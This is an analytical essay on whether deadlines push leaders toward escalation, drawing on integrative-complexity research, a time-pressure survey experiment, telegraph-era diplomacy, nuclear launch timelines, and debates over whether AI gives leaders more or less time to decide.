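P is time pressure, the time needed divided by the time available. V is 1 if the trigger was violent and 0 otherwise. The number b is the effect of time pressure after a non-violent trigger, and b + d is its effect after a violent one. If time pressure itself raises the risk of violence, b should be above zero, because governments facing a non-violent trigger were not under attack when they had to decide.

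The other conditions to control for should include distance, recent fighting between the two states, the military balance and the threat leaders perceived at the time, all as they stood before the response. Controlling for the length of the crisis, for example, would be a mistake because violence can make a crisis longer. The sample should also include near crises and disputes in which leaders never came to expect fighting, since a sample of crises alone could hide part of the effect.

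Researchers could take a cruder first step with the existing data by comparing fast and slow responses to non-violent triggers only. That would exclude invasions, but not governments that responded quickly because they had already decided what to do. To account for those, researchers would need delays unrelated to what leaders wanted, such as a broken cable or a storm that held up a messenger. If governments that lost a day by accident escalated more often than similar governments that didn't, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to their intentions.

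Even a well-designed study might not have enough cases. Suppose that 40 per cent of unhurried governments escalate. By the standard formula, a study needs about 95 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent among hurried governments. Detecting a rise to 50 per cent requires about 385 in each group, and a rise to 45 per cent requires about 1,500. The ICB dataset has 1,131 crisis actors, but several often belong to the same crisis, so there are fewer independent cases. Researchers could probably find a large effect of time pressure in data of this size, but they could easily miss a modest one.

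## Does less time make people decide worse, or more aggressively?

Psychologists can test the effect of time pressure directly by giving some people less time than others. They can measure how well people think, for instance whether they notice that a question has a second side, and how aggressive their choices are. It helps to keep these two outcomes separate, because bad thinking doesn't always lead to force.

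Most research on real leaders is about their thinking, because they leave behind speeches, letters and minutes. The clearest evidence on aggressive choices comes from an experiment with members of the American public. So neither traces the effect of a short deadline on a leader's decision to use force.

### How researchers score a leader's thinking

The usual measure is integrative complexity, a score for how far a text distinguishes several viewpoints and connects them. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) explains the scoring. A coder scores a passage about a single idea, usually one paragraph, from 1 to 7. The examples in this table are invented.

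| Score | What the coder looks for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single viewpoint with no exceptions | The missiles threaten us, so we must destroy them. |
| 3 | At least two viewpoints that the writer takes seriously, with no link between them | An air strike would remove the missiles. Our allies think it would start a war. |
| 5 | A trade-off or other link between the viewpoints | The more force we use in Cuba, the likelier Moscow is to move against Berlin, so we need a step that shows resolve without forcing a reply. |
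| 7 | A general principle that explains how such links work | Governments can accept losses they can hide but not losses they must admit, so how hard we can press depends on how much of the deal stays secret. |

Coders give scores of 2, 4 and 6 to passages that only hint at the next level. They pick at least five paragraphs at random for each person in each period and average the scores. To qualify, a new coder must produce scores that correlate at 0.85 or higher with an expert's.

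The score depends on how an argument is structured, not on what it recommends, so someone could make a level-5 case for invading Cuba or a level-1 case for leaving the missiles alone.

There is fairly direct evidence that having less time lowers the score. Suedfeld and colleagues report that in simulation experiments, planning and decisions became less integrated when time was limited, when people had an unsuitable amount of information, or when things were going badly. Under these conditions, people tend to give the response that comes to them most readily and leave out qualifications and alternatives. Scores on paragraph-completion tests are also generally higher when people have had time to think beforehand and face little or no time limit. Early versions of these tests allowed a minute or two per paragraph, and some later ones allowed ten.

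Some of this effect may have little to do with how well people think. A person with ninety seconds to write has less time to include a second viewpoint, even if he has one in mind. Speech also tends to score lower than writing. If ministers switch from memoranda to telephone calls as a crisis peaks, their scores could fall even if they are thinking as well as before.

### Crises that ended in war and crises that didn't

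*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored the complexity of leaders' messages from five crises. Two of them, July 1914 and Korea in 1950, ended in war. The other three ended peacefully: the 1911 Agadir crisis between France and Germany over Morocco, the 1948 Berlin blockade, and Cuba in 1962. Messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

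This fits Holsti's finding from the 1914 telegrams that leaders increasingly felt they had no choice. Similarly, in an analysis of nine paired crises in *War Motives*, complexity was higher in those that stayed peaceful.

The complexity of people's reasoning often falls even when nobody is in a hurry, so a shortage of time may not explain why leaders in 1914 thought more crudely. In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) scored the complexity of UN General Assembly speeches about the Middle East from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Except in the Soviet speeches, complexity dropped in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, when delegates were not usually working against a deadline of days.

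Surprise attacks are even harder to explain by time pressure. Suedfeld and colleagues cite research showing that the attacker's complexity drops beforehand and the victim's doesn't. The attacker chooses the date, so it has more control over the timing than anyone else. More likely, its leaders have already made up their minds and no longer have a reason to discuss alternatives. If so, a low complexity score sometimes reflects a decision already made rather than haste.

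Raphael (1982), in *Integrative Complexity Theory and Forecasting International Crises*, studied American and Soviet leaders from 1946 to 1962 to see whether their complexity scores fell just before the Berlin crises of June 1948 and June 1961. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, the scores fell in the months before each crisis but rose during the crisis itself. If time pressure were the main influence on these scores, we would expect them to be lowest during the crisis. Neither crisis was especially fast, though, so the pattern might be different when leaders have only hours.

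Suedfeld and colleagues describe reductions in the complexity of writing by novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association during periods of acute social stress, although the writing had nothing to do with the crisis. These people had no crisis decisions to make, so a lack of time for such decisions can't explain the reductions.

Psychologists have two main explanations for such changes. The first, the disruptive stress account, is that severe and prolonged strain wears people down until they can no longer think in complex ways. For example, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's complexity score fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, by which time his army was much weaker. It rose sharply as soon as he decided to surrender. The second, the cognitive manager account, is that people ration mental effort and spend more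 of it on problems that are both important and difficult. A crisis should then raise complexity at first, and lower it only if the leader runs out of energy or has too many other problems to solve.

Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found signs of both patterns among Kennedy's advisers. Overall, the Americans' thinking stayed moderately complex even at the most dangerous moments. According to the 2003 account, complexity first rose as the advisers recognised the importance of the problem and weighed solutions, then fell as no resolution appeared and options closed off.

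The exceptions were President Kennedy and his brother Robert, whose complexity scores didn't fall. Suedfeld and colleagues say that the brothers were the only people in the group who knew of the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey. Everyone in the group faced the same deadline, so the deadline alone can't explain the difference. Knowing that there was a way out may have mattered more than the time left. This is only two people, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, but it suggests that a leader who has an acceptable option can think well under a tight deadline.

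Guttieri and colleagues also compared the hawks of October 1962, who wanted early military action against Cuba, with the doves, who wanted patience and diplomacy. The complexity of their reasoning did not differ significantly. This is evidence that a leader can make a more aggressive choice without reasoning any worse.

### Is simple thinking bad thinking?

Suedfeld and colleagues argue that complex thinking is neither good nor bad in itself. At the Munich conference of 1938, Neville Chamberlain's thinking was comparatively complex and Hitler's was simple, and Hitler outmaneuvered him. Churchill's simple view of Nazi Germany as a gangster state looks much better in hindsight than Chamberlain's attempt to balance deterrence with reassurance. Complex thinking also takes time and can draw attention to trivial details. Researchers testing a computer decision-support system found no link between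 how complex decisions were and how good they were.

So a leader may decide well despite a fall in complexity, or make a terrible choice despite keeping a high score. Stress also affects leaders differently. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's thinking stayed relatively complex in crises that simplified his colleagues' thinking, as did the Duke of Wellington's a century earlier. Presidents who consulted more advisers and considered more options showed smaller drops in complexity. Came's *Complexity and crisis*, a thesis about George W. Bush, also treats the harm that stress does to thinking as well established but not universal.

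Many stressful crises also ended well. George opens his 1986 chapter by noting that American and Soviet leaders had got through confrontations over Berlin, Korea, the Middle East, Cuba and the Indian Ocean without a shooting war. Stress doesn't always ruin decisions, then, but this record can't show that leaders still thought clearly under stress, because fear of nuclear war may have kept them cautious even when they were thinking badly.

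A more basic problem is that coders score what leaders say, which may not reflect how they think. A leader may speak simply to look firm, or in a more complex way to look reasonable. Comparing public statements with private ones is one way to check, since leaders have less reason to put on a show in private. Of five studies that Suedfeld and colleagues list, two found the difference we would expect if leaders were doing this, and three didn't. One of the two is the Cuban study, in which the Americans' private statements were significantly more complex than their public ones. This somewhat weakens the comparison between 1914 and 1962, because a blunt diplomatic message may have been blunt on purpose.

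The field has also been small. According to Suedfeld's own review, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians*, he and his students wrote most of the early studies, though more researchers have joined since.

### Complexity and violence in 142 crises

Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, used software to score 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders. He matched the scores to crises from 1918 to 2019 in the ICB dataset. He had enough text for 142 of the 175 crises that involved at least one of the three countries.

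The software only approximates what trained coders do, and the scores fall in a narrow range, from 1.29 for the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964 to 2.58 for Britain when Hitler remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936. These two cases illustrate the same point as Munich. Britain used the most complex crisis language in the collection when it decided to let the remilitarisation stand.

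Morrison found that leaders' language was less complex in the two months before a crisis began, much as Raphael had found for Berlin. During a crisis, complexity was lower if violence had triggered it, but higher when leaders faced a threat of grave damage or a threat to their country's existence. That is not what we would expect if more stress always made thinking cruder. It is consistent with Beardsley and colleagues' finding that states were more careful about returning fire when the stakes were that high.

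He also tested whether simpler thinking went with harsher responses, which he ranked from 1 (words or inaction) to 4 (violence). He found no significant link once he controlled for whether the trigger was violent and how grave the threat was. Without those controls, the link was significant, and each one-point drop in complexity went with a response about 0.8 steps harsher. An attack can make leaders both speak more simply and respond with violence, which could explain the difference.

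Morrison's dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), gives more support to the worry about crude thinking. He compared two predictions, that complex thinkers would avoid violence because they are better at working out solutions with an opponent, and that simple thinkers would avoid it because they look resolute and opponents leave them alone. After controlling for several other factors, he found that lower complexity went with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which favours the first prediction. This is some evidence that crises go worse when leaders think simply, but he found no significant link between complexity and who started the violence. He also didn't measure how much time leaders had, so his data can't separate leaders who thought simply because they were hurried from those who were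 stubborn.

### Fifteen seconds or thirty

Hermann's simulation in the 1960s couldn't isolate the effect of time on people's choices, because threat and surprise changed along with it. *Shooting From the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, came much closer to doing so. It appeared as a working paper in August 2025, and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online on 23 June 2026.

Rathbun and colleagues think deterrence is mostly a gut reaction shaped by human evolution. Many other scholars see it as cool calculation, in which a state fights over something minor so that opponents will respect its threats later. Rathbun and colleagues argue that for much of human history, people who hit back without thinking were safer, because an opponent who sees you weighing the costs may conclude that you will back down. Reasoning, they argue, evolved for persuading others and reaching agreements.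 They therefore expected people who decide quickly to favour force and people who reflect to favour diplomacy.

In June 2023 the researchers recruited 1,253 American adults online and asked them to imagine being president. In the scenario, a hostile state has massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour that matters to American interests, and has refused an American demand to withdraw. The hostile state isn't a democracy, has no nuclear weapons, and has a military about half as strong as the American forces in the region. Half of the participants also read that, as president, they had threatened serious military consequences.

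On the last screen, participants chose between continuing to look for a diplomatic solution and ordering fighter planes to strike the challenger's ground and air forces. One group read that a rapid response was necessary and that they should try to choose within 15 seconds. They also saw a timer counting down. The other group had to wait at least 30 seconds and read that they should think carefully about the pros and cons.

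The predicted probability of choosing air strikes was 0.28 in the fast group and 0.21 in the slow group. The odds of choosing strikes were 1.48 times as high in the fast group, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01). Having made a threat also increased support for strikes by a similar amount.

If 100 people decided quickly and 100 decided slowly, about seven more of the fast group would choose to bomb. If 21 per cent is the right figure for the slow group, then given the paper's standard error, anything from about 23 to 35 per cent is plausible for the fast group. Even in a hurry, 72 per cent of people chose diplomacy.

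Rathbun and colleagues assigned people to the two conditions at random, so the difference in their choices is good evidence that something about the conditions affected them. An invasion or a prior decision to fight can't explain this difference, as they might in the historical data. It is less obvious which aspect of the conditions changed people's choices.

Rathbun and colleagues gave their slow group more time, but they also told it to weigh advantages and disadvantages. That instruction might have made people more diplomatic even without the extra seconds. UChicago News' *Why fight?* describes seven experiments in public places in Chicago, in which more than 1,000 people could give money to someone else or take it. Encouraging people to deliberate made them less likely to escalate by taking more money after a perceived slight, and even very simple questions had an effect.

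We don't know whether haste made people choose strikes more often or waiting made them choose strikes less often, because everyone was either hurried or slowed down. If people left to themselves would have chosen strikes 28 per cent of the time, as the hurried group did, then the 15-second prompt had no effect and the whole difference came from making the other group wait and think. If they would have chosen strikes 21 per cent of the time, as the slowed group did, the whole difference came from haste. In the first case, a government could make leaders more careful by adding a pause, while in the second, taking time away makes them more dangerous. A third group with no timer and no instructions would have helped to settle this.

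The fast participants weren't short of time, either. They took 7 seconds on average, less than half the time they had, while the slow group took about 43. They had also read about the crisis on earlier screens, before the clock started. They hurried because someone told them to. Their situation may resemble that of a president whose adviser insists on an immediate decision, but it is quite different from that of a president who runs out of time to check whether an attack is real.

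Kennedy's advisers came up with a third option, the blockade. Hurried leaders may also escalate because they don't get as far as thinking of a third option, and researchers can't detect this with a survey that supplies the options.

The imaginary opponent was also too weak to destroy an American city, so a participant who ordered a strike risked relatively little even within the story. People might react differently to time pressure, perhaps by becoming more cautious, if a mistake could kill millions.

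Finally, the participants were ordinary people deciding alone, with no real consequences. Rathbun and colleagues found no significant sign that the effect depended on a person's hawkishness, education or political ideology, and they take this to mean that it reflects a widespread human tendency. But these tests could easily have missed real differences. For example, the estimated effect was about twice as large for people without a degree as for graduates, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Leaders may also differ from the public in ways that nobody measured. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, 2018) found that people vary in how well they cope with time pressure in risky choices, and those who reach high office may be unusually good at it and may also be unusually sure of themselves.

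Rathbun and colleagues tried to extend findings about the public to leaders by analyzing 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, with more than 142 million words. They measured how closely intuitive words, such as "hunch" and "feel", were related in use to words about deterrence, such as "credible" and "resolute", and to words about cooperation. Intuitive words were more closely related to deterrence than deliberative words like "examine" and "calculate" were, and less closely related to cooperation. The difference was 0.10 for deterrence and −0.17 for cooperation, on a measure that works roughly like a correlation.

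The test is ingenious, but the words are ambiguous. Diplomats often write "we feel" when they mean "we think", and an office preparing for negotiations will naturally examine and study things. The analysis also doesn't show how long an official took to decide. A separate survey of 1,615 Americans doesn't measure decision time either. It found that people who trust their gut were more likely to say the United States must demonstrate its resolve, while people who enjoy hard thinking were neither more nor less likely to say so. Both studies support a link between intuition and deterrence, but only the experiment changed how quickly people decided.

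Rathbun and colleagues say they used time pressure to bring out gut reactions, and they treat the effect of time limits in real crises as a separate question.

### When haste hardens a choice and when it softens one

If hurried people fall back on their first impulse, the effect of haste depends on what that impulse is. A simple formula makes this clearer:

chance of force = h × g + (1 − h) × d

Haste makes leaders more likely to act on first impulse, so it makes force more likely only if they are more inclined to use force at first than they would be after careful thought. Suppose haste raises the chance that a leader acts on first impulse from 30 to 80 per cent. If the first impulse has a 60 per cent chance of being to use force, and careful thought has a 20 per cent chance of ending in force, the overall chance of force rises from 32 to 52 per cent. If those chances are instead 10 and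 40 per cent, it falls from 31 to 16 per cent.

Kennedy's advisers, who were enthusiastic about an air strike early on, were in the first situation. China's leaders in 1950 may have been in the second, since they still intervened in Korea after two weeks of argument.

First impulses also change with the situation. Rathbun and colleagues took their method from research on cooperation. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an article they cite for it by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, reports that hurried people were more generous. Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result, but if it is even partly right, haste doesn't make people more aggressive in general. The people in Rand's games were deciding whether to share money, while the imaginary president had just had a demand ignored. Provocation may make the first impulse violent. A public threat could make it more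 so, since backing down is then more damaging, though the working paper doesn't report whether haste had a larger effect on participants who had made one.

Governments also have plans, unlike survey participants, and a hurried president is likely to use whatever his staff has already prepared. In 1914 the Russian generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone, so the plan they had ready was the dangerous one. If the prepared response to an unclear warning is to move forces to safety and wait for confirmation, a hurried decision might be safer than one made after a long argument.

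Deadlines can also make people less aggressive for a reason that has little to do with gut reactions. As a deadline gets close, each side has to face what will happen if there is no agreement, and a concession that looked unacceptable a week earlier may seem small by comparison. This can happen even when people have had plenty of time to think. Kennedy's offer to remove the missiles from Turkey may be an example, because he made it after eleven days of thinking about the crisis, when an invasion was getting close.

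A side facing a deadline may give in or refuse, depending partly on what the other side demands. In 1914, Serbia accepted most of Austria-Hungary's demands before the deadline, while Belgium refused Germany's.

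## Does AI shorten or lengthen the time that leaders have?

Even if short deadlines make leaders more likely to escalate, AI will add to that danger only if it leaves them with less time than they need. People had the same worry about the electric telegraph and the ballistic missile. Both sped up crises, but how much time leaders had also depended on how governments adapted.

### The telegraph

Before the telegraph, messages between governments travelled at the speed of a horse or a sailing ship, and the delay could help or hurt. On 18 June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain, partly over British restrictions on American trade. Britain had announced two days earlier that it would lift the restrictions, but the news took weeks to cross the Atlantic, and a telegraph cable might have prevented the war.

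In November 1861 an American warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and took two Confederate envoys off it. The first transatlantic cable had failed three years earlier, so the news took nearly three weeks to reach London, and Britain's demand for the envoys took almost as long to reach Washington. By then tempers had cooled, and the United States let the envoys go.

Nickles (2003) covers both crises in *Under the Wire*, a history of how the telegraph changed diplomacy. He argues that statesmen made more emotional decisions as disputes moved faster, and that public opinion often pushed them towards war when a crisis developed quickly. Steury (2004), in a review also titled *Under the Wire*, explains that before the telegraph, the public usually formed its opinion only after a crisis was over. Once news travelled in hours, governments had to deal with public opinion while they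 were still deciding.

The telegraph also gave embassies more work, because staff had to encode and encipher each message before sending it, and decipher and decode the far larger number that came in. So the telegraph cut the time available for a decision and, at least at first, added to the time needed.

Steury admires the book but doubts that speed did as much harm as Nickles suggests. He says that speed "certainly was not the issue" in July 1914, because Vienna took more than three weeks to produce its ultimatum. Telegrams were also too expensive for diplomats to use freely. In 1866, the American secretary of state, William Seward, sent an enciphered telegram to France that cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Prices later fell a lot, but on 13 July 1914 the American vice-consul general in Budapest still sent his warnings of war by post to save money. They reached Washington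 on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war.

CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) takes the opposite view, that diplomacy failed in 1914 because diplomats couldn't cope with the speed and volume of telegrams. It cites the telegrams between the Kaiser and the Tsar on 29 and 30 July, which crossed and caused confusion.

These accounts mostly describe different parts of the crisis. Steury is right that the telegraph didn't force anyone to hurry in early July. Crossed telegrams may have done real damage in the last few days, but a faster link might have prevented some of it, since messages cross when one side sends its next message before the other's has arrived.

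Foreign ministries also adapted. In 1859 the British Foreign Office hired resident clerks to deal with telegrams that arrived after hours. Ambassadors lost much of their independence, but consulting them still added expertise and slowed decisions, which made a catastrophic mistake less likely. Steury thinks diplomats complained about the telegraph more than the harm warranted, and soon learned to cope with it.

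### Thirty minutes' warning

A Russian land-based missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, according to *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* (Brown and Lewis). The president has only part of that time to decide. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute estimate of what would happen. The table groups its steps into five stages.

| Stage | Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
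|---|---:|---|
| Detection | 0–1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| Analysis | 1–4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America |
| Consultation | 4–10 | Staff alert the president, call his advisers and brief him on the options |
| Decision | 10–17 | The president deliberates while radars confirm the attack |
| Execution | 17–27 | The president gives the order and proves his identity, and crews fire the land-based missiles |

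The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. On this timeline the president has about eight minutes between the start of his briefing and the deadline for his order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who similarly estimate that he would have less than ten minutes.

That deadline applies only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed. Bombers based in the United States take 8 to 12 hours. A president willing to retaliate with submarines and bombers doesn't have to decide in eight minutes, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) pointed out.

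Governments partly solved the problem of fast missiles by building weapons that could survive an attack. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) conclude that a president would feel strong pressure to fire land-based missiles within minutes only during a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. They consider this scenario extremely unlikely. If an enemy aimed at only a few of the missiles, hundreds would be left. They think a president is more likely to face an enemy's use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, and would then have hours or days to respond, with no exact deadline.

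Their conclusions rest on 33 interviews, a workshop and two exercises, so they are expert judgements rather than measurements. They also depend on the president being able to reach his forces after an attack. If he thought he was about to lose that ability, surviving submarines would reassure him much less.

The United States has nevertheless kept the option to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on this option. They still want to keep it, because an enemy that can't count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. Critics reply that it could lead a president to start a nuclear war over a false alarm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that waiting for the attack to land would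 reduce that risk, but even one nuclear explosion on American soil would be catastrophic.

In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system show an attack. Staff recognised each false alarm before the president had to decide anything. That is somewhat reassuring, but a handful of cases is too few to tell how often they would do so during a crisis, when an attack would seem much more plausible.

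Governments also found faster ways to talk to each other. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct link, the hotline. *Better Speed Urged For Official Communications*, a newspaper article from May 1964, reports that the American ambassador in Moscow needed about an hour to get a telephone call through to Washington, because it had to pass through a Soviet exchange. That is twice as long as a missile takes to arrive. The ambassador could not use the hotline, which was for heads of government and foreign ministers.

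Missiles still took about thirty minutes to arrive through all these changes. Submarines that could survive an attack gave the president longer to decide, while the plan to launch on warning preserved the option of launching before the missiles landed. Other responses made matters worse, such as Moscow's decision in 1962 to send B-59 and other submarines to sea with nuclear torpedoes.

### Where AI could save time

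AI can't do much to speed up the detection of a missile in flight, because satellites already pick up its exhaust within about a minute. Analysis takes another three minutes in Blair's timeline. If software could do that work instantly and everyone trusted it, the president would have about eleven minutes instead of eight. That gain is worthwhile, but faster analysis could add little more, because ground radars can't confirm an attack until the missiles come into view.

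AI could save much more time before a launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend looking for signs that an enemy is preparing to strike, so the president's staff can start preparing options and calling advisers early. If software found such signs in satellite images a day sooner than analysts would, leaders would gain hours rather than minutes. But preparations are harder to interpret than a missile's exhaust, since a country that fears an attack may move its launchers for the same reasons as a country planning one.

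The time needed for consultation depends mostly on people. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, in both exercises and real alerts, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. AI could prepare a clearer summary for advisers, but it can't get them to a telephone. Chambers and colleagues suggest more training, a handbook for nuclear crises and more reliable connections, none of which requires AI.

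AI probably can't save leaders much time in deciding, either, unless governments let it make the decision. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. AI could draft options faster, but the president would still have to read them and think about what the other side might do.

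A leader whose forces can carry out an order faster can wait longer before giving it. According to Brown and Lewis, the American launch process takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. AI that helps an army find targets and attack them sooner can therefore give its own government more time to decide, but it leaves the opponent less time to respond.

### How much of the saved time goes on checking?

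The hope that AI will give leaders more time rests mainly on how quickly it recognises patterns. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that if algorithms detected a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to deliberate.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, think this overlooks the time people will need to check the machine's answer. They give three reasons for checking. A system that is nearly always right can still be wrong when it matters. It can also make mistakes that a person looking at the same data would not. And people often can't see how it reached its conclusion, so checking takes even longer. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train a launch-detection system on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones.

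An incident in September 1983 shows that a useful check can be quick. A Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Messmer, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He treated the warning as false. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

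Petrov needed only an independent reason to doubt the system, not an explanation of how it had gone wrong. Radars can also provide independent evidence, and in Blair's timeline they confirm the attack while the president is already deliberating. A check that staff can run in the background doesn't have to use up the leader's time. Amoroso and colleagues are right that checking may cancel out the time AI saves, but this is most likely where there is no independent source of information, or where the leader won't begin to consider options until the check is finished.

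The time saved also depends on how much people trust the system. Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. When staff trust the system too little, they may repeat work it has done correctly, and the leader gains no time. When people trust it too much, leaders get extra minutes but may spend them planning a response to an attack that isn't happening.

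### How AI could take time away

Horowitz also sets out the case that AI will leave leaders with less time. Armed forces want AI partly so that they can act faster than an opponent can decide how to respond. A government that expects to fight armed forces with this advantage may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might therefore plan to launch them on warning of an attack, or give local commanders advance permission to use them.

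AI could lead governments to rush decisions even if it speeds up warfare less than they expect, because leaders act on the time they think they have. Kennedy planned around a ten-day estimate that was probably wrong. A government that overestimates its opponent's AI could adopt a hurried launch plan against a threat that doesn't exist.

AI might also make it easier to find weapons that would otherwise survive a first strike. Drones and sensors could track mobile missile launchers on land, and underwater sensors could track submarines as they pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A government that believed an enemy could destroy its submarines could no longer count on them to retaliate later. The thirty-minute deadline, which now matters mostly for land-based missiles, would then matter for much more of its force. This threat to leaders' time seems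 greater than the help from faster analysis, since leaders could lose the option of waiting altogether.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon, because it poses problems that better algorithms alone won't solve. After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker still has to pass its location to a weapon and hit it before it moves. To disarm a country, the attacker must do this for many launchers at nearly the same moment, while the defender tries to hide them. Tracking submarines would take a very large number of quiet, long-lasting sensors, and it's hard to send signals through seawater.

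Horowitz gives other reasons for scepticism. Leaders don't like to give up control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, so neither has much reason to hand nuclear decisions to an unreliable system. Nuclear planners have also long prepared for the possibility of sudden defeat in a conventional war. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to settle the dispute. His best guess is that governments will take fewer risks with AI if they're confident their nuclear forces would survive an attack. On that view, the United States has less reason to hurry than North Korea or perhaps Pakistan.

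### When both kinds of time shrink

In a hypothetical crisis, a government has 30 minutes to respond to a warning and needs 20 of them to check it, consult and decide. If its opponent uses AI to attack faster, the government has only 15 minutes, five fewer than it needs.

| Invented case | Minutes available | Minutes needed | Time pressure | Minutes to spare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 10 |
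| Faster attack, AI cuts the work to 5 minutes | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Faster attack, work takes as long as before | 15 | 20 | 1.33 | −5 |
| Faster attack, AI cuts the work to 5 minutes but adds 8 of checking | 15 | 13 | 0.87 | 2 |

If the government's own AI cuts the work from 20 minutes to 5, time pressure falls by half, even though the government has half as much time as before. If the work still takes 20 minutes, the government runs out of time. Time pressure eases only when the time needed falls by a larger proportion than the time available, which here means cutting the work to less than 10 minutes.

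The government has the same 10 minutes to spare in the first two rows, although their ratios differ, so a fixed delay, such as taking 12 minutes to find an adviser, would make it run out of time in either case. The last row shows how quickly checking can use up the gain.

Five minutes is probably optimistic too. Suppose that 12 of the original 20 minutes went on analysis and 8 on people talking and thinking. Even if AI made the analysis instantaneous, the government would still need 8 minutes, and the ratio would be 0.53. That's still an improvement, but AI couldn't improve it further without taking over some of the talking and thinking.

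The example also assumes that the two governments have the same technology. If only the attacker has good AI, the third row describes the defender's situation. If both sides race to adopt AI, each could face more or less time pressure than before, depending on whether their weapons or their analysis improves faster.

### Pressure from above in Gaza

So far, the clearest reports of AI leaving people with less time concern targeting rather than nuclear warning. Amoroso and colleagues discuss 2023 and 2024 investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call into software that the Israeli military reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. According to anonymous sources, automation increased the number of targets the military found from 50 a year to 100 a day. People still had to approve them, but one source said there was no time to look into a target in depth. Another described spending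 about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to make sure the target was male.

These claims come from press interviews with anonymous sources, and the Israeli military has disputed the reporting. The interviews can't show how typical the 20-second checks were.

If the accounts are accurate, though, AI added to time pressure without any action by the enemy. One source said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues call this induced scarcity of time, as opposed to the inherent scarcity in nuclear warning, where the missile's flight time sets the limit. Suppose that ten officers each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets. With 100 targets a day they have 48 minutes for each, and with 1,000 they have less than five. Their commanders could restore the 48 minutes by adding staff or accepting fewer targets, but they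 can't lengthen a missile's flight.

These officers' experience undermines the assumption that people will spend the time AI saves on thinking. Similarly, once the telegraph let governments get answers sooner, they began to ask for more of them. But the officers were choosing targets in a war that had already begun, so we can't infer from their experience how long a president would have in a crisis.

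### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and in Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Over the next few days the two nuclear-armed countries attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles, and on 10 May they agreed to stop.

The crisis moved fast once the shooting began, but India had taken fifteen days to respond to the Pahalgam attack. As in July 1914, one government decided slowly, and a few very hurried days followed for both sides.

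*AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (Afzal, 2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, treats the crisis as an early sign of what AI will do. Afzal writes that both sides increasingly relied on surveillance and targeting systems that combined live data with older intelligence, and that drones watched movements near the border in near real time. She says that in at least one phase, quick detection led to faster alerts and left less time between detection and response, and that political leaders stayed in control.

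Afzal's claim that AI shortened the time for decisions in May 2025 is conjecture. She doesn't name an AI system that either side used, say which phase she means, or give the number of minutes lost. India and Pakistan both used drones, but a drone can send live video to a person without any AI. Both armies may well have used AI to sort the footage. To show that this left their leaders less time, a researcher would need to know when a particular warning reached Delhi or Islamabad, what software had handled it, and how long the leaders would have had without that software.

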